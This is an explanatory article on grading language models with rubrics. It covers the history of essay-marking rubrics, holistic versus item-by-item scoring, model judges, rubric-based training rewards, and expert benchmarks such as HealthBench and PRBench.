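# Rubrics for evaluating and training language models

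## What a rubric is and how models came to be graded by one

A rubric is a written set of criteria for grading an answer. Teachers have used rubrics for decades to mark essays. Since about 2023, researchers and AI companies have increasingly used them to grade the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They publish some of the grades in benchmark tables as a measure of how good a model is, and use others in training so that the model learns to write answers that score well.

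In an invented example, a user writes to a model: "I take ibuprofen every day for my back, and my doctor has just put me on lisinopril for my blood pressure. Can I keep taking both?" The model replies: "Daily ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure and work against the lisinopril. Check with your doctor or pharmacist before you go on with it, and keep taking the lisinopril as prescribed in the meantime." A rubric for this question could have the five criteria in the table, where the last column gives the verdicts on this reply.

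| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril on blood pressure | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| States that the two drugs together can harm the kidneys | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Advises the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist before continuing | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Names another painkiller, such as acetaminophen | Optional | 0.3 | No |
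| Avoids telling the user to stop the lisinopril | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The labels and weights follow a scheme that *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used for medical and scientific questions. The reply earns 2.6 of the 3.9 available points, or 0.67. The table shows that it lost the other third because it never mentions the kidneys and offers no other painkiller. Oddly, an empty reply would score 0.23, because it would earn the points for not telling anyone to stop their lisinopril.

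Each row of the table is a criterion. Some papers say "item" instead, and some call the whole list a checklist. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of the field that has not gone through peer review, writes the arithmetic in general form. A rubric has k criteria, each with a weight w. A grader gives each criterion a score c between 0 and 1, and the score of the whole answer is the weighted average:

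S = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between a question with five criteria and one with twenty. In the example every c is 0 or 1, but the formula allows other values.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, list four properties that set a rubric apart from a bare score or a loose written comment. The criteria are explicit, have a definite structure, are independent of each other, and can be checked by another grader with the same result. Independence is hard to achieve even in a five-line rubric. A reply that misses the interaction between the two drugs is unlikely to send the user to a pharmacist, so it will tend to fail both the first and third criteria.

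The ibuprofen rubric is prompt-specific, so it is useless for any other question. A general rubric ("the answer is accurate", "the answer is concise") applies to every question but has no criteria about specifics such as kidneys. A constitution is more general still. It is a written set of principles for a model's behaviour from which people or models can draw narrower criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the relation in terms of probability. A constitution is a prior P(R), a distribution over possible criteria before anyone has seen a question, and a prompt-specific rubric comes from P(R | x), the distribution updated on the question x. They grant that not all the systems they survey perform exact Bayesian updating, but the notation still helps show that constitutions and rubrics differ in degree, by how much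 the criteria depend on the particular question.

### Origins in essay marking

The word "rubric" comes from *ruber*, Latin for red. Medieval monks who copied sacred books began each major section with a large red letter, and "rubric" came to mean a heading. James Popham, an education professor at UCLA, gives this history in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), an article for ASCD, an American association of educators. He writes that specialists who scored student essays adopted the word around the 1970s for their scoring rules, and he suspected that they liked it because it was harder to understand than "scoring guide".

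The practice of grading by rubric predates the term. *What Is Old Is New Again*, a history of writing assessment, traces it to the scales of the early twentieth century. The scale that Milo Hillegas developed in 1912 was a series of sample texts ranked by quality, with no criteria. Teachers compared their pupils' work with the samples, which ranged from near-gibberish written by Hillegas himself to passages by Jane Austen and the Brontës. Scales that scored each element of the writing separately followed in the 1920s.

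The modern rubric grew out of a study of how much graders disagree. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers from six fields, among them English teachers, lawyers and business executives, grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers had nine grades to choose from and no common standard. They gave 94% of the papers at least seven of the nine grades, and every paper at least five. The median correlation between two readers was .31, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the tastes of individual readers. Diederich and colleagues studied the rest with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding things that vary together, and found five "schools of thought".

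Bob Broad describes the outcome in *To Tell the Truth*, the opening chapter of *What We Really Value* (2003). The researchers sorted the readers' comments into 55 categories under seven headings and ended with five factors: ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. According to Broad, some version of that list has guided nearly every large writing test since. So the five-part essay rubric began as a description of what different readers cared about, which test-makers then turned into a standard that all readers had to share.

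Broad thinks something was lost in that step, because a short list leaves out the dozens of other qualities, such as tone or interest, by which readers also judge. He grants that rubrics did a great deal of good. When the alternative was a multiple-choice grammar test, they made grading actual writing respectable and affordable, and they gave students a public account of the standard. His objection also applies to grading language models. High agreement among graders who follow the same rubric is evidence that they can apply it, but much weaker evidence that it captures what makes an answer good.

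Popham complained instead that many published rubrics had criteria that fitted only one test task. Such criteria sped up scoring and helped scorers agree, but they gave teachers nothing to teach. Prompt-specific rubrics for models are also written for a single task. The complaint probably applies less to them, because a developer can train a model on thousands of questions, each with its own rubric, while a teacher usually has a single task from which to judge a skill.

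### Holistic, analytic and atomic grading

Educators distinguish two ways of using criteria, and language model researchers have added a third, finer one. In holistic scoring, the grader gives the whole answer one score, such as 7 out of 10 for the ibuprofen reply, or simply prefers it to another reply. Chen and colleagues give MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chatbots, as an example. In analytic scoring, the grader rates several dimensions separately, with perhaps 4 out of 5 for accuracy, 2 for completeness and 5 for clarity. G-Eval, a scoring method from the same year, works this way. The third way uses atomic criteria, each narrow enough for the grader to answer yes or no, like the rows of the table above.

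The vocabulary is not settled. *The Rules of the Game* divides rubrics into only two types and counts any item-by-item grading as analytic, so one paper may call a rubric analytic while another calls it a list of atomic criteria. Popham defines a rubric as having a written description of each level of quality, such as what separates a 3 from a 4 for organization. A list of yes-or-no items has no such descriptions, and many educators would call it a checklist. Chen and colleagues treat a holistic rubric as a precursor of a true rubric.

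Finer criteria make it easier to see what went wrong, and they make each decision smaller. They also shift work onto whoever writes the list, because a reply earns credit only for what is on it. A curt, confusing reply that made the same three points about ibuprofen would also score 0.67. A holistic grader would probably mark it down, but might not be able to say by how much or why.

Most rubrics apply to a model's final answer, but some apply to the intermediate steps of its reasoning or to the actions of an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task. The usual reason for grading steps is that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty logic.

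### Judges, rewards and the limits of checking

Human graders are too slow and too expensive for most of this work, so researchers give the grading to another language model, called the judge. They put the question, the answer and usually the criteria into a prompt and ask for a verdict. Papers also call the judge a verifier, grader or autorater. The judge is easy to confuse with the rubric because they so often appear together, but the rubric is the standard and the judge is whatever applies it. A judge can also give an overall impression without a rubric, and a physician can grade with a rubric by hand.

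Scores become training material through reinforcement learning. A model writes an answer and receives a number for it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with high numbers become more likely. The number is the reward, and the model in training is the policy. Shan and Shao give the typical objective, which is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

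Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The second term penalizes the policy π for drifting from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this training, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy can drift to increase reward, but how well the reward measures quality depends entirely on where r comes from.

One source of scores for training is a reward model. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, many thousands of times, and a second model learns from these choices to score any answer, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. Reinforcement learning on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model works for any kind of question, but its standard of quality is stored in its parameters, where nobody can read or edit it. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models also tend to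 pick up superficial features of the preferred answers, such as their length or formatting.

A verifiable reward does not rely on human preferences. A program compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs its code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. This has worked very well for mathematics and programming, where solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. It does not work for the ibuprofen question, which has countless good replies, all worded differently, so there is no reference text to match and no test to run. The same is true of a research report, a letter or a travel plan. Choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice version of the question would not show that a model can advise a patient.

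A language model judge can grade answers to open questions without a rubric, and many researchers have used one this way. The judge's standard is then implicit, and *The Rules of the Game* describes the resulting verdicts as often unreliable and inconsistent. With a rubric, the developer writes the standard down, the judge applies it, and the weighted score becomes the reward. Gunjal and colleagues observe that a verifiable reward is then a special case, a rubric with one criterion and a weight of 1. This is mathematically correct, but the verifiable reward was trustworthy because the check was mechanical, and a rubric for an open question usually replaces that check with a language model's opinion.

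A small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a paper on a software framework for rubric grading, shows all the parts together. The prompts were 402 instructions, each with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and the judge was a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The reward was the normalized rubric score. Fifty training steps cost about $12 in judge fees. On 81 prompts outside the training set, the mean score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The final score is probably slightly inflated, because the experimenters saved ten versions of the model during training and picked the best one on those same 81 prompts.

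### What rubrics have been used for since 2022

Several projects introduced written criteria in different ways. In Constitutional AI, published by Anthropic in 2022, a model used written principles to give feedback on answers. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, scored answers to unsafe requests against short written rules. HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark, uses criteria written by physicians for medical conversations. OnlineRubrics, a method from the same year, added new criteria during training. The table dates each use by when it became prominent, and earlier uses all continued after later ones began.

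| Years | Use | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Principles and scoring prompts for models that grade other models | Constitutional AI, MT-Bench, G-Eval |
| 2024 | Rewards for safe behaviour | Rule-based rewards |
| 2025 | Expert benchmarks, and rewards for training in general | HealthBench, Gunjal and colleagues |
| 2025–2026 | Revision of rubrics during training, and studies of how rubrics fail | OnlineRubrics |

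The surveys of 2026 present this history as a progression. Chen and colleagues divide it into five phases, from explicit criteria for evaluation (up to 2023) to rubrics that models generate and revise themselves (from 2026), and they argue that advances in rubrics and in models drove each other. Shan and Shao call the move from single scores to written criteria a "paradigm shift". *The Rules of the Game* also describes an "evolutionary trajectory", but in how people build rubrics rather than what they use them for.

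This is the surveys' interpretation of lines of work that overlapped in time but, as Chen and colleagues say, were otherwise independent. Even their first phase fits only loosely. They describe the rubrics of those years as mainly evaluation tools and name Constitutional AI as a representative case, but Constitutional AI was a training method from the start, and Shan and Shao classify it as one. Grading also does not always move from the whole to the parts. American essay markers scored elements separately in the 1920s and again in 1961. In 1966 researchers showed that readers who had first discussed sample papers together could agree fairly well on a single overall score, and holistic scoring became the dominant method over the next two decades.

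## Choosing between one overall score and separate criteria

A developer with a rubric must still decide how the judge will use it. The judge can read the whole rubric and give the answer one score, or it can give a verdict on each criterion and have a program combine them into a score. It can also give one score without seeing the rubric. Papers use "holistic" for a single score whether or not the judge saw the rubric, so studies whose results on holistic grading seem to conflict may have tested different procedures.

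### One reply graded three ways

The reply about ibuprofen and lisinopril, which left out the kidney risk, shows the difference. The two overall scores in the table are invented, and the last row uses the verdicts and weights from the rubric above.

| Procedure | What the judge reads | What it returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-free overall score | Question and reply | One number | 8 out of 10 |
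| Rubric-informed overall score | Question, reply and all five criteria | One number | 6 out of 10 |
| Separate verdicts | Question, reply and criteria | Yes, no, yes, no, yes | 0.67 |

A judge without a rubric could reasonably give the reply an 8, since everything in it is correct and the advice is sensible. The instructions for such a judge are usually short. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), a paper on questions that have no agreed answer, reprints a typical prompt containing the question "to what extent is this a good response". The prompt gives the scale as 0 to 10 at the start and 1 to 10 further down, which suggests that researchers have specified these scores loosely.

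With the rubric, the judge would notice that the reply fails an essential criterion and might lower its score to a 6, but the judge decides how much to deduct. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes two prompts for testing what the rubric adds. In the first, the judge sees two answers and a list of criteria and picks the answer that satisfies the criteria better overall. The second is identical except that it omits the list, so the judge has to decide for itself how to weigh accuracy, helpfulness, depth and clarity.

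*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, calls the rubric-informed score "implicit aggregation" and the sum of separate verdicts "explicit aggregation". A judge that aggregates implicitly can account for how criteria interact. It might, for example, count sending the user to a pharmacist as partly making up for the missing kidney warning. A weighted sum cannot do that, and the computation it needs typically grows in proportion to the number of criteria. According to the survey, implicit aggregation did better when Gunjal and colleagues compared the two as training rewards.

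Whether the judge has a rubric may matter more than how it combines the criteria, at least for exams. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a frontier model wrote one rubric for each exam, and judges of very different cost then graded the same answers. With the rubric, the small judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without it, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. But nearly all of the benefit came from the official answer inside the rubric, so the experiment is good evidence for giving a judge the answer key and weaker evidence for dividing the standard into criteria.

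### Four early designs

MT-Bench (2023) scored answers with almost no rubric. It had 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 either rated an answer from 1 to 10 or chose between two answers. The prompt listed general qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy but set no standard for the particular question. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Those preferences were choices between two answers, so the result does not show that people would have given a single answer the same rating as GPT-4.

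G-Eval, from the same year, graded one dimension at a time, such as the coherence of a summary. The judge received a definition of the dimension, wrote out its own steps for evaluating it, and then filled in a score. G-Eval did not simply take the number that the judge wrote. It averaged all the possible scores s, weighting each by the probability p(s) that the judge would give it:

score = Σ p(s) · s

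If a judge has a 60% chance of writing 4 and a 40% chance of writing 3, the score is the weighted average, 3.6. This separates answers that would otherwise tie at 4. With GPT-4 as judge, the scores for news summaries had a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.51 with human ratings. *Judging the Judges* used the same kind of averaging and found that a five-point scale did slightly better than a seven-point one on a subset of HealthBench.

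LLM-Rubric (2024), by Hashemi and colleagues, starts from the fact that human raters disagree with each other. Chen and colleagues describe the method as modelling each rater's judgement separately instead of looking for one true score. A judge answered nine questions about a conversation, on topics such as naturalness and the quality of citations, and the researchers recorded the probability of each possible answer. They then trained a small neural network, the calibration network, to use these probabilities to predict a given person's answers, including their overall satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 4. Some of the network's parameters were shared by all raters and others were specific to one rater. The typical error was under half a point, about half as large as without calibration. The network learned from people's overall ratings how much each of the nine questions mattered, so nobody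 had to choose weights. However, the developer needs ratings from the people whose judgement the network is meant to predict.

TICK (2024), by Cook and colleagues, had a model turn each instruction into a yes/no checklist. For example, an instruction to write a 100-word product description that mentions the price would produce one question about the length and another about the price. Compared with scoring the answer directly, using the checklist raised exact agreement between the judge and human preferences from 46.4% to 52.2%. Agreement among human raters also rose when they used the checklists, from 0.194 to 0.256 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the structure standardizes human judgement too, though a good deal of disagreement remained.

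### Yes/no items and graded scales

TICK's checklist differs from a direct score by dividing the judgement into parts and making each part a yes/no decision. A developer could make one of these changes without the other, for example by rating each part from 1 to 5.

A practical argument for yes/no items is that the levels of a graded scale are hard to define. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to write a description for every point of a five-point scale. The developers found that even experts would struggle to tell the levels apart for some criteria, so they used yes/no items for those. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a review of studies in health care, reports the same trouble with neighbouring points on a scale and recommends breaking broad concepts into specific items. Mallinar and colleagues (2026) did this with graded rubrics for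 health answers and kept only the yes/no items relevant to each query. Chen and colleagues report that agreement between raters improved significantly.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for models that search the web and write long reports, compared human verdicts with those of three model judges. Agreement, measured by macro F1, was between 0.53 and 0.57 on a three-level scale that allowed partial credit, and between 0.72 and 0.76 with yes/no grading. Macro F1 averages a judge's accuracy over the grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell answers apart.

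The gain of about 20 points overstates the advantage of yes/no grading, because agreement by chance is more likely with two levels than with three. If all grades were equally common, a judge that guessed at random would score about 0.33 with three levels and 0.5 with two. Yes/no grading still does better after allowing for this.

Other evidence favors graded scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges matched human graders most closely on a scale of 0 to 5, and it cites earlier studies in which people rated text more consistently on fine scales than on yes/no ones. The two sets of findings probably concern different kinds of question. A yes/no item suits a question such as whether a reply mentions the kidneys, but fluency comes in degrees, so a yes/no item about it makes each rater choose their own cut-off.

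*VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how safely chatbots handle mental health conversations, replaced a rubric-informed judgement with narrow questions. In early versions, the judge received the whole rubric and the conversation in one prompt. It now follows a flow chart of up to 35 questions, most of them yes/no, starting with the most severe harms. Once it finds a fault under one dimension, it skips that dimension's remaining questions because the severity of the fault determines the rating. The change raised agreement among clinicians and between clinicians and the judge. The yes/no format may not be the only reason, since the flow chart also fixes the order of the questions and stops early.

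### Essay scoring under both kinds of rubric

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compares the scores of five open models with human scores on three large sets of school essays. ASAP 2.0 has one overall (holistic) score per essay, while DREsS and ELLIPSE have separate (analytic) scores for three and six traits, respectively. Each model graded with both a short prompt, which gave only the trait names and the scale, and a long one, which described what each score requires. The table shows how closely Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the five, agreed with the human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and large misses count for much more than small ones.

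| Essays | Human scoring | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall score | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| DREsS | Three traits | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | 0.321 | 0.235 |

Agreement was highest for the overall score, but this does not show that overall scoring is easier for models, because no essay in the study had both an overall score and trait scores. American students in grades 6 to 10 wrote the ASAP essays, while people learning English wrote most of the others, and the human graders, traits and scales also differed.

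The comparison of prompts is sounder, because each model graded the same essays twice. The full rubric raised agreement on overall scores for all five models, but it lowered agreement on trait scores in seven of ten cases, raised it in two and made no difference in one. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with each other. If they are right, scoring each trait in a separate call might help, but they did not test this.

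Agreement also varied widely between traits, which the low averages don't show. On ELLIPSE with the short prompt, agreement was 0.566 for cohesion, close to the result for overall scores, and 0.203 for grammar. The model marked grammar about one point too low on a five-point scale. Five essays with human scores were usually enough to detect this kind of consistent error on ELLIPSE, and a developer can then correct it by adding the missing point back. The models are also old by now, and the study left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

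### Dividing the answer or the standard

In the essay study, people had already chosen the traits. A judge can also do the dividing itself by splitting a text into parts, and the choice of text matters. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. The judges labeled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported by the reference. An answer that omitted part of the reference counted as partially supported.

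Zhang compared four prompts. The first told the judge to list the claims in the candidate answer and check each against the reference. The second told it to list the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covered them, and the third told it to do both. The fourth, the holistic prompt, gave the judge a short rubric covering correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, and told it not to break the answer up. The table gives the percentage of correct labels on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers. Half of the candidates were complete and half contained only some of the answers.

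| Judge | Divides the candidate | Holistic | Divides both | Divides the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 80.3 | 93.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 75.5 | 86.8 |

The ibuprofen reply shows why dividing the candidate into claims did so badly. A judge that lists the reply's claims will find a warning about blood pressure, a referral to a doctor or pharmacist and an instruction to keep taking the lisinopril. All three are sound, but nothing on the list would lead the judge to notice that the reply leaves out the kidneys. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it judged them this way. In a smaller test, explicitly telling the judge to consider completeness did not close the gap.

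In this paper, a judge that split the reference answer into parts was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the holistic judge and used 28 to 29% more tokens. Chen and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that holistic judges beat atomic ones where completeness matters, but that is true only of atomic judges that split the candidate answer. A prompt-specific rubric resembles a split reference because it lists in advance what a good answer should contain, so the paper's results support such rubrics more than they count against them.

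On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions, splitting the candidate answer into claims worked at least as well as holistic grading for every judge. Judges had to catch false statements, and checking claims one at a time seems to help with that.

The ASQA result depends on a strict idea of completeness. Zhang made the incomplete answers by taking the first half of the reference's answers, and a judge that divides the reference will detect almost exactly that kind of omission. When Zhang personally labelled 60 examples and counted some short but correct answers as fully supported, dividing the candidate did slightly better than the other methods and dividing the reference did worst. On answers written by models, a judge that divided the reference called most of the nominally complete ones incomplete, and some of them probably were. A developer has to decide how much an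 answer must cover before deciding how to check it.

Chen and colleagues report that, in work by Li and colleagues (2025), detailed rubrics helped judges on reasoning tasks but hurt on coding tasks when they included irrelevant criteria. They also cite Pathak and colleagues (2025), who found that rubrics written for a particular programming question did far better than generic ones. Together, the two results suggest that detailed rubrics are safe for coding tasks if their criteria fit the question.

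### Agreement on the parts and error about the whole

Most of the studies so far count agreement between graders as success. A grading method is reliable if different graders, or the same grader on different days, give the same scores. It is valid if the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. In the standard theory of test scores, the correlation between a score and any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. The median correlation between readers in Diederich's study was .31, so a typical reader's grades could not have correlated above about .56 with anything else, including the true quality of the essays. Low reliability therefore limits validity, but high reliability does not guarantee it, which was also Broad's objection to essay rubrics.

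Narrow items are attractive because they raise reliability, but the total score they produce can be far from the truth. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a Polish study in which a judge graded three legal decisions written by models for an exam for the public procurement appeals board. The judge had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave the decisions between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with between 8 and 37 points. Three decisions are a very small sample, but the mechanism is plausible. A decision can cover most of what a rubric lists and still reach an unlawful result, and if the judge deducts points for the error under only one criterion, the total stays high.

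Chen and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers compared rubric scores with business conversion rates. Criteria about users' trust predicted the rates but criteria about technical capability did not, so averaging the two made the score less predictive. Better agreement on the technical criteria would not have helped.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) offers some evidence for holistic judgement. Practising attorneys judged model-generated answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three intended levels of quality. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons in which they picked the better of two answers. Rankings from the comparisons had an average Spearman correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150, close to no correlation, for rankings from the rubric scores. *SoK* adds that the attorneys agreed only moderately when they used the rubric, and that a GPT-5.4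 judge also matched the attorneys' orderings better when it compared answers than when it used the rubric.

But the two methods differed in more than the rubric. The attorneys compared two answers at a time, while a rubric scores each answer on its own. *SoK* reports that, on American law exams, a judge that used the rubric to compare answers did as well as one that used it to score each answer separately. The attorneys' individual comparisons matched the intended order only about two times in three, and the high correlation came from pooling many of them. The researchers set that order when they generated the answers, and a client might rank them differently.

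Schools use the same approach under the name comparative judgement. An examiner reads two essays and decides which is better, and after many such decisions by many examiners, an algorithm puts all the essays in order. A common model gives each essay a quality q and sets the probability that essay A beats essay B to

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B))

The algorithm finds the values of q that best fit the recorded decisions. An essay whose q is one point higher than its opponent's should win about 73% of the time. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* describes this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, as the usual basis for training reward models on human preferences. The ranking alone does not show whether even the best essay is any good. Examiners solve this by adding example essays at the grade boundaries, as the exam board AQA explains in *Could comparative judgement replace traditional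 exam marking?*.

According to AQA's *Comparative Judgement*, the method's biggest advantage is that many examiners judge each piece of work, so no single rogue judgement can decide the result. Several independent markers using a rubric would offer much the same protection, so this is mainly an argument for more judges. Advocates also claim that relative judgements are easier for people and more valid, which is an argument for the method itself. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* extends the claim to AI judges, which the organisation has begun to use alongside people. The organisation runs these assessments for schools, so it has a stake in the claim.

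### What an overall judgement leaves out

Separate verdicts show that the ibuprofen reply is missing the kidney warning, which a score of 6 out of 10 or a loss to another reply would not show. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that overall scores are also harder to reproduce, and that they require a strong judge because the judge has to combine many considerations reliably in a single step.

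Separate scores also make the judge's errors visible. Kucia and colleagues could tell that Llama was too harsh on grammar and nearly right on cohesion only because the human graders had scored the two traits separately. In an overall score, a harsh judgement of grammar and a generous one of content could cancel out. The human graders' overall scores had a correlation of 0.71 with essay length, compared with 0.47 for the model's. Longer essays may have been better, but we can't tell from a single score how much the graders were rewarding length. Judges that compare pairs of answers also tend to favour longer answers, and are influenced by the position of each answer.

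A judge can explain an overall score in words, as the prompt in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* requires. But a free-form explanation may not cover the same points for every answer, so a developer cannot use these explanations to count how many of a thousand answers failed to mention the kidneys.

A developer can use both approaches together, using separate criteria to find faults and having experts compare a sample of whole answers to check that a higher score means a better answer. This check is more useful after a model has trained on the rubric, because judges with the rubric and judges without it may then disagree about whether the model has improved. A judge can also combine the two approaches by comparing an answer with a fixed example and giving a reason for each criterion. *SoK* notes that nobody has tested this combined method on legal answers.

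### Matching the method to the task

The choice depends mostly on what the developer wants to learn from the score. The evidence for the rows below varies widely in strength, and some rows are based on a single study.

| Task | Suitable method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with an official answer | A rubric that contains the answer, which even a small judge can apply | *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* |
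| Finding what an answer leaves out | Yes/no checks drawn from a complete reference | Zhang |
| Finding false claims in an answer | Checks on each claim the answer makes | Zhang |
| Long research reports | Yes/no criteria without partial credit | *ResearchRubrics* |
| Harm in mental health conversations | Narrow questions, most severe harms first | *VERA-MH* |
| An overall grade for a school essay | One score, with a full description of each level | Kucia and colleagues |
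| Feedback on separate traits of an essay | A score per trait from a short prompt, corrected against a few human scores | Kucia and colleagues |
| Computer code | Criteria specific to the question, with irrelevant ones removed | Li and colleagues and Pathak and colleagues, as Chen and colleagues report them |
| Predicting how particular people will rate an answer | Several questions, combined by a network trained on those people's ratings | LLM-Rubric, as Chen and colleagues describe it |
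| Ranking expert legal work | Many comparisons of whole answers | *JudgmentBench* |

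## Rubrics written by experts

Separate criteria help only if they are the right ones. For questions about medicine, law or finance, developers often pay professionals to write them. OpenAI did this for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations released in May 2025. A group of 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all, or roughly ten per conversation. Among the ten professional benchmarks compared in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), HealthBench has more than twice as many criteria as any other whose size is public.

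### HealthBench and its successor

Like the ibuprofen rubric, each HealthBench rubric applies to one conversation. A criterion has positive points if it describes something a good reply contains and negative points if it describes a fault. The score is the share of the available points that the reply earns. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, the criteria cover accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness, and whether the reply tells people to seek care when they should.

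*ResearchRubrics* cites a macro F1 of 0.709 for agreement between the judge, GPT-4.1, and physicians. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the judge was a little less than halfway from guessing to perfect agreement, and many individual verdicts are open to dispute. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of criteria, but a consistent tendency to be too generous or too strict does not.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 67.2% on HealthBench. An average like this doesn't show how much replies to the same question vary, which matters because a patient usually asks once and could get the worst reply. *ResearchRubrics* reports that scores fell by about a third when the HealthBench researchers counted only the worst of 16 replies to each question.

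In 2026 OpenAI followed with HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks based on clinicians' work. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that in about a third of the examples physicians were trying to make a model fail. For every task, a physician who specialized in the relevant field also wrote an answer, with web access and no time limit.

Wizwand, a website that compiles benchmark results, lists the models' scores, which it attributes to OpenAI, in *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* and the physicians' score in *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*.

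| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, which runs on GPT-5.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |

A system called MDIA tops both lists with 62.7, but Wizwand does not attribute that figure to OpenAI. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026, does about as well as its latest frontier models on a group of health evaluations that includes this one.

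GPT-5.4 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5. Putting GPT-5.4 inside a product for clinicians added another 10.9 points, so most of the recent gain came from whatever the product adds around the model.

The physicians' score shows that one physician's reply covers fewer than half of the weighted points that another physician thought worth listing. A busy specialist may leave out things that a model routinely includes, so the last row is not enough to conclude that the models are better doctors. The benchmark does limit the reward for including everything, by deducting points from replies longer than 2,000 characters. OpenAI built the benchmark, used GPT-5.4 as the judge, and has the highest score in its own table. Language models tend to favour replies from their own family, so a judge from another company would make OpenAI's lead more convincing.

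### A sample rubric from PRBench

PRBench applies HealthBench's method to law and finance. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks with 10 to 30 criteria each. About 30% of the tasks are conversations with several turns, in which an expert wrote the user's side and an open model replied. The rubric applies only to the last reply.

One of these conversations opens with a user asking how a bank can keep its liquidity coverage ratio above the legal minimum, without being forced to sell assets, if government bonds lose value and lenders demand more collateral. The ratio divides the assets the bank could quickly turn into cash by the net cash it expects to pay out over 30 days of stress. The table paraphrases some of the criteria that Akyürek and colleagues print for this conversation.

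| Criterion | Category | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the formula for the ratio | Financial accuracy | +10 |
| Defines one point of failure and uses it everywhere, such as a ratio below 100% within five days | Instruction following | +10 |
| Gives at least three early warning signs with numbers | Practical utility | +10 |
| Names all four steps to take after a warning: payment timing, same-day borrowing, better collateral, asset sales | Practical utility | +10 |
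| Says to use secured borrowing that the bank has arranged in advance | Practical utility | +7 |

Someone with no training in finance could check most of these criteria, because each contains the answer. The fourth is less well designed. It combines four steps, although PRBench's own rules forbid putting several requirements in one criterion, so a reply with three of the steps loses all ten points. It also requires a particular plan, so a bank treasurer who proposed a different but workable plan would get no credit for it.

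PRBench's criteria are as atomic as HealthBench's, because the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts. Chen and colleagues still classify PRBench as analytic, perhaps because every criterion belongs to a category.

### From recruitment to a finished rubric

The benchmarks differ in subject, but their developers followed much the same procedure, and a team writing its own rubric could use it too.

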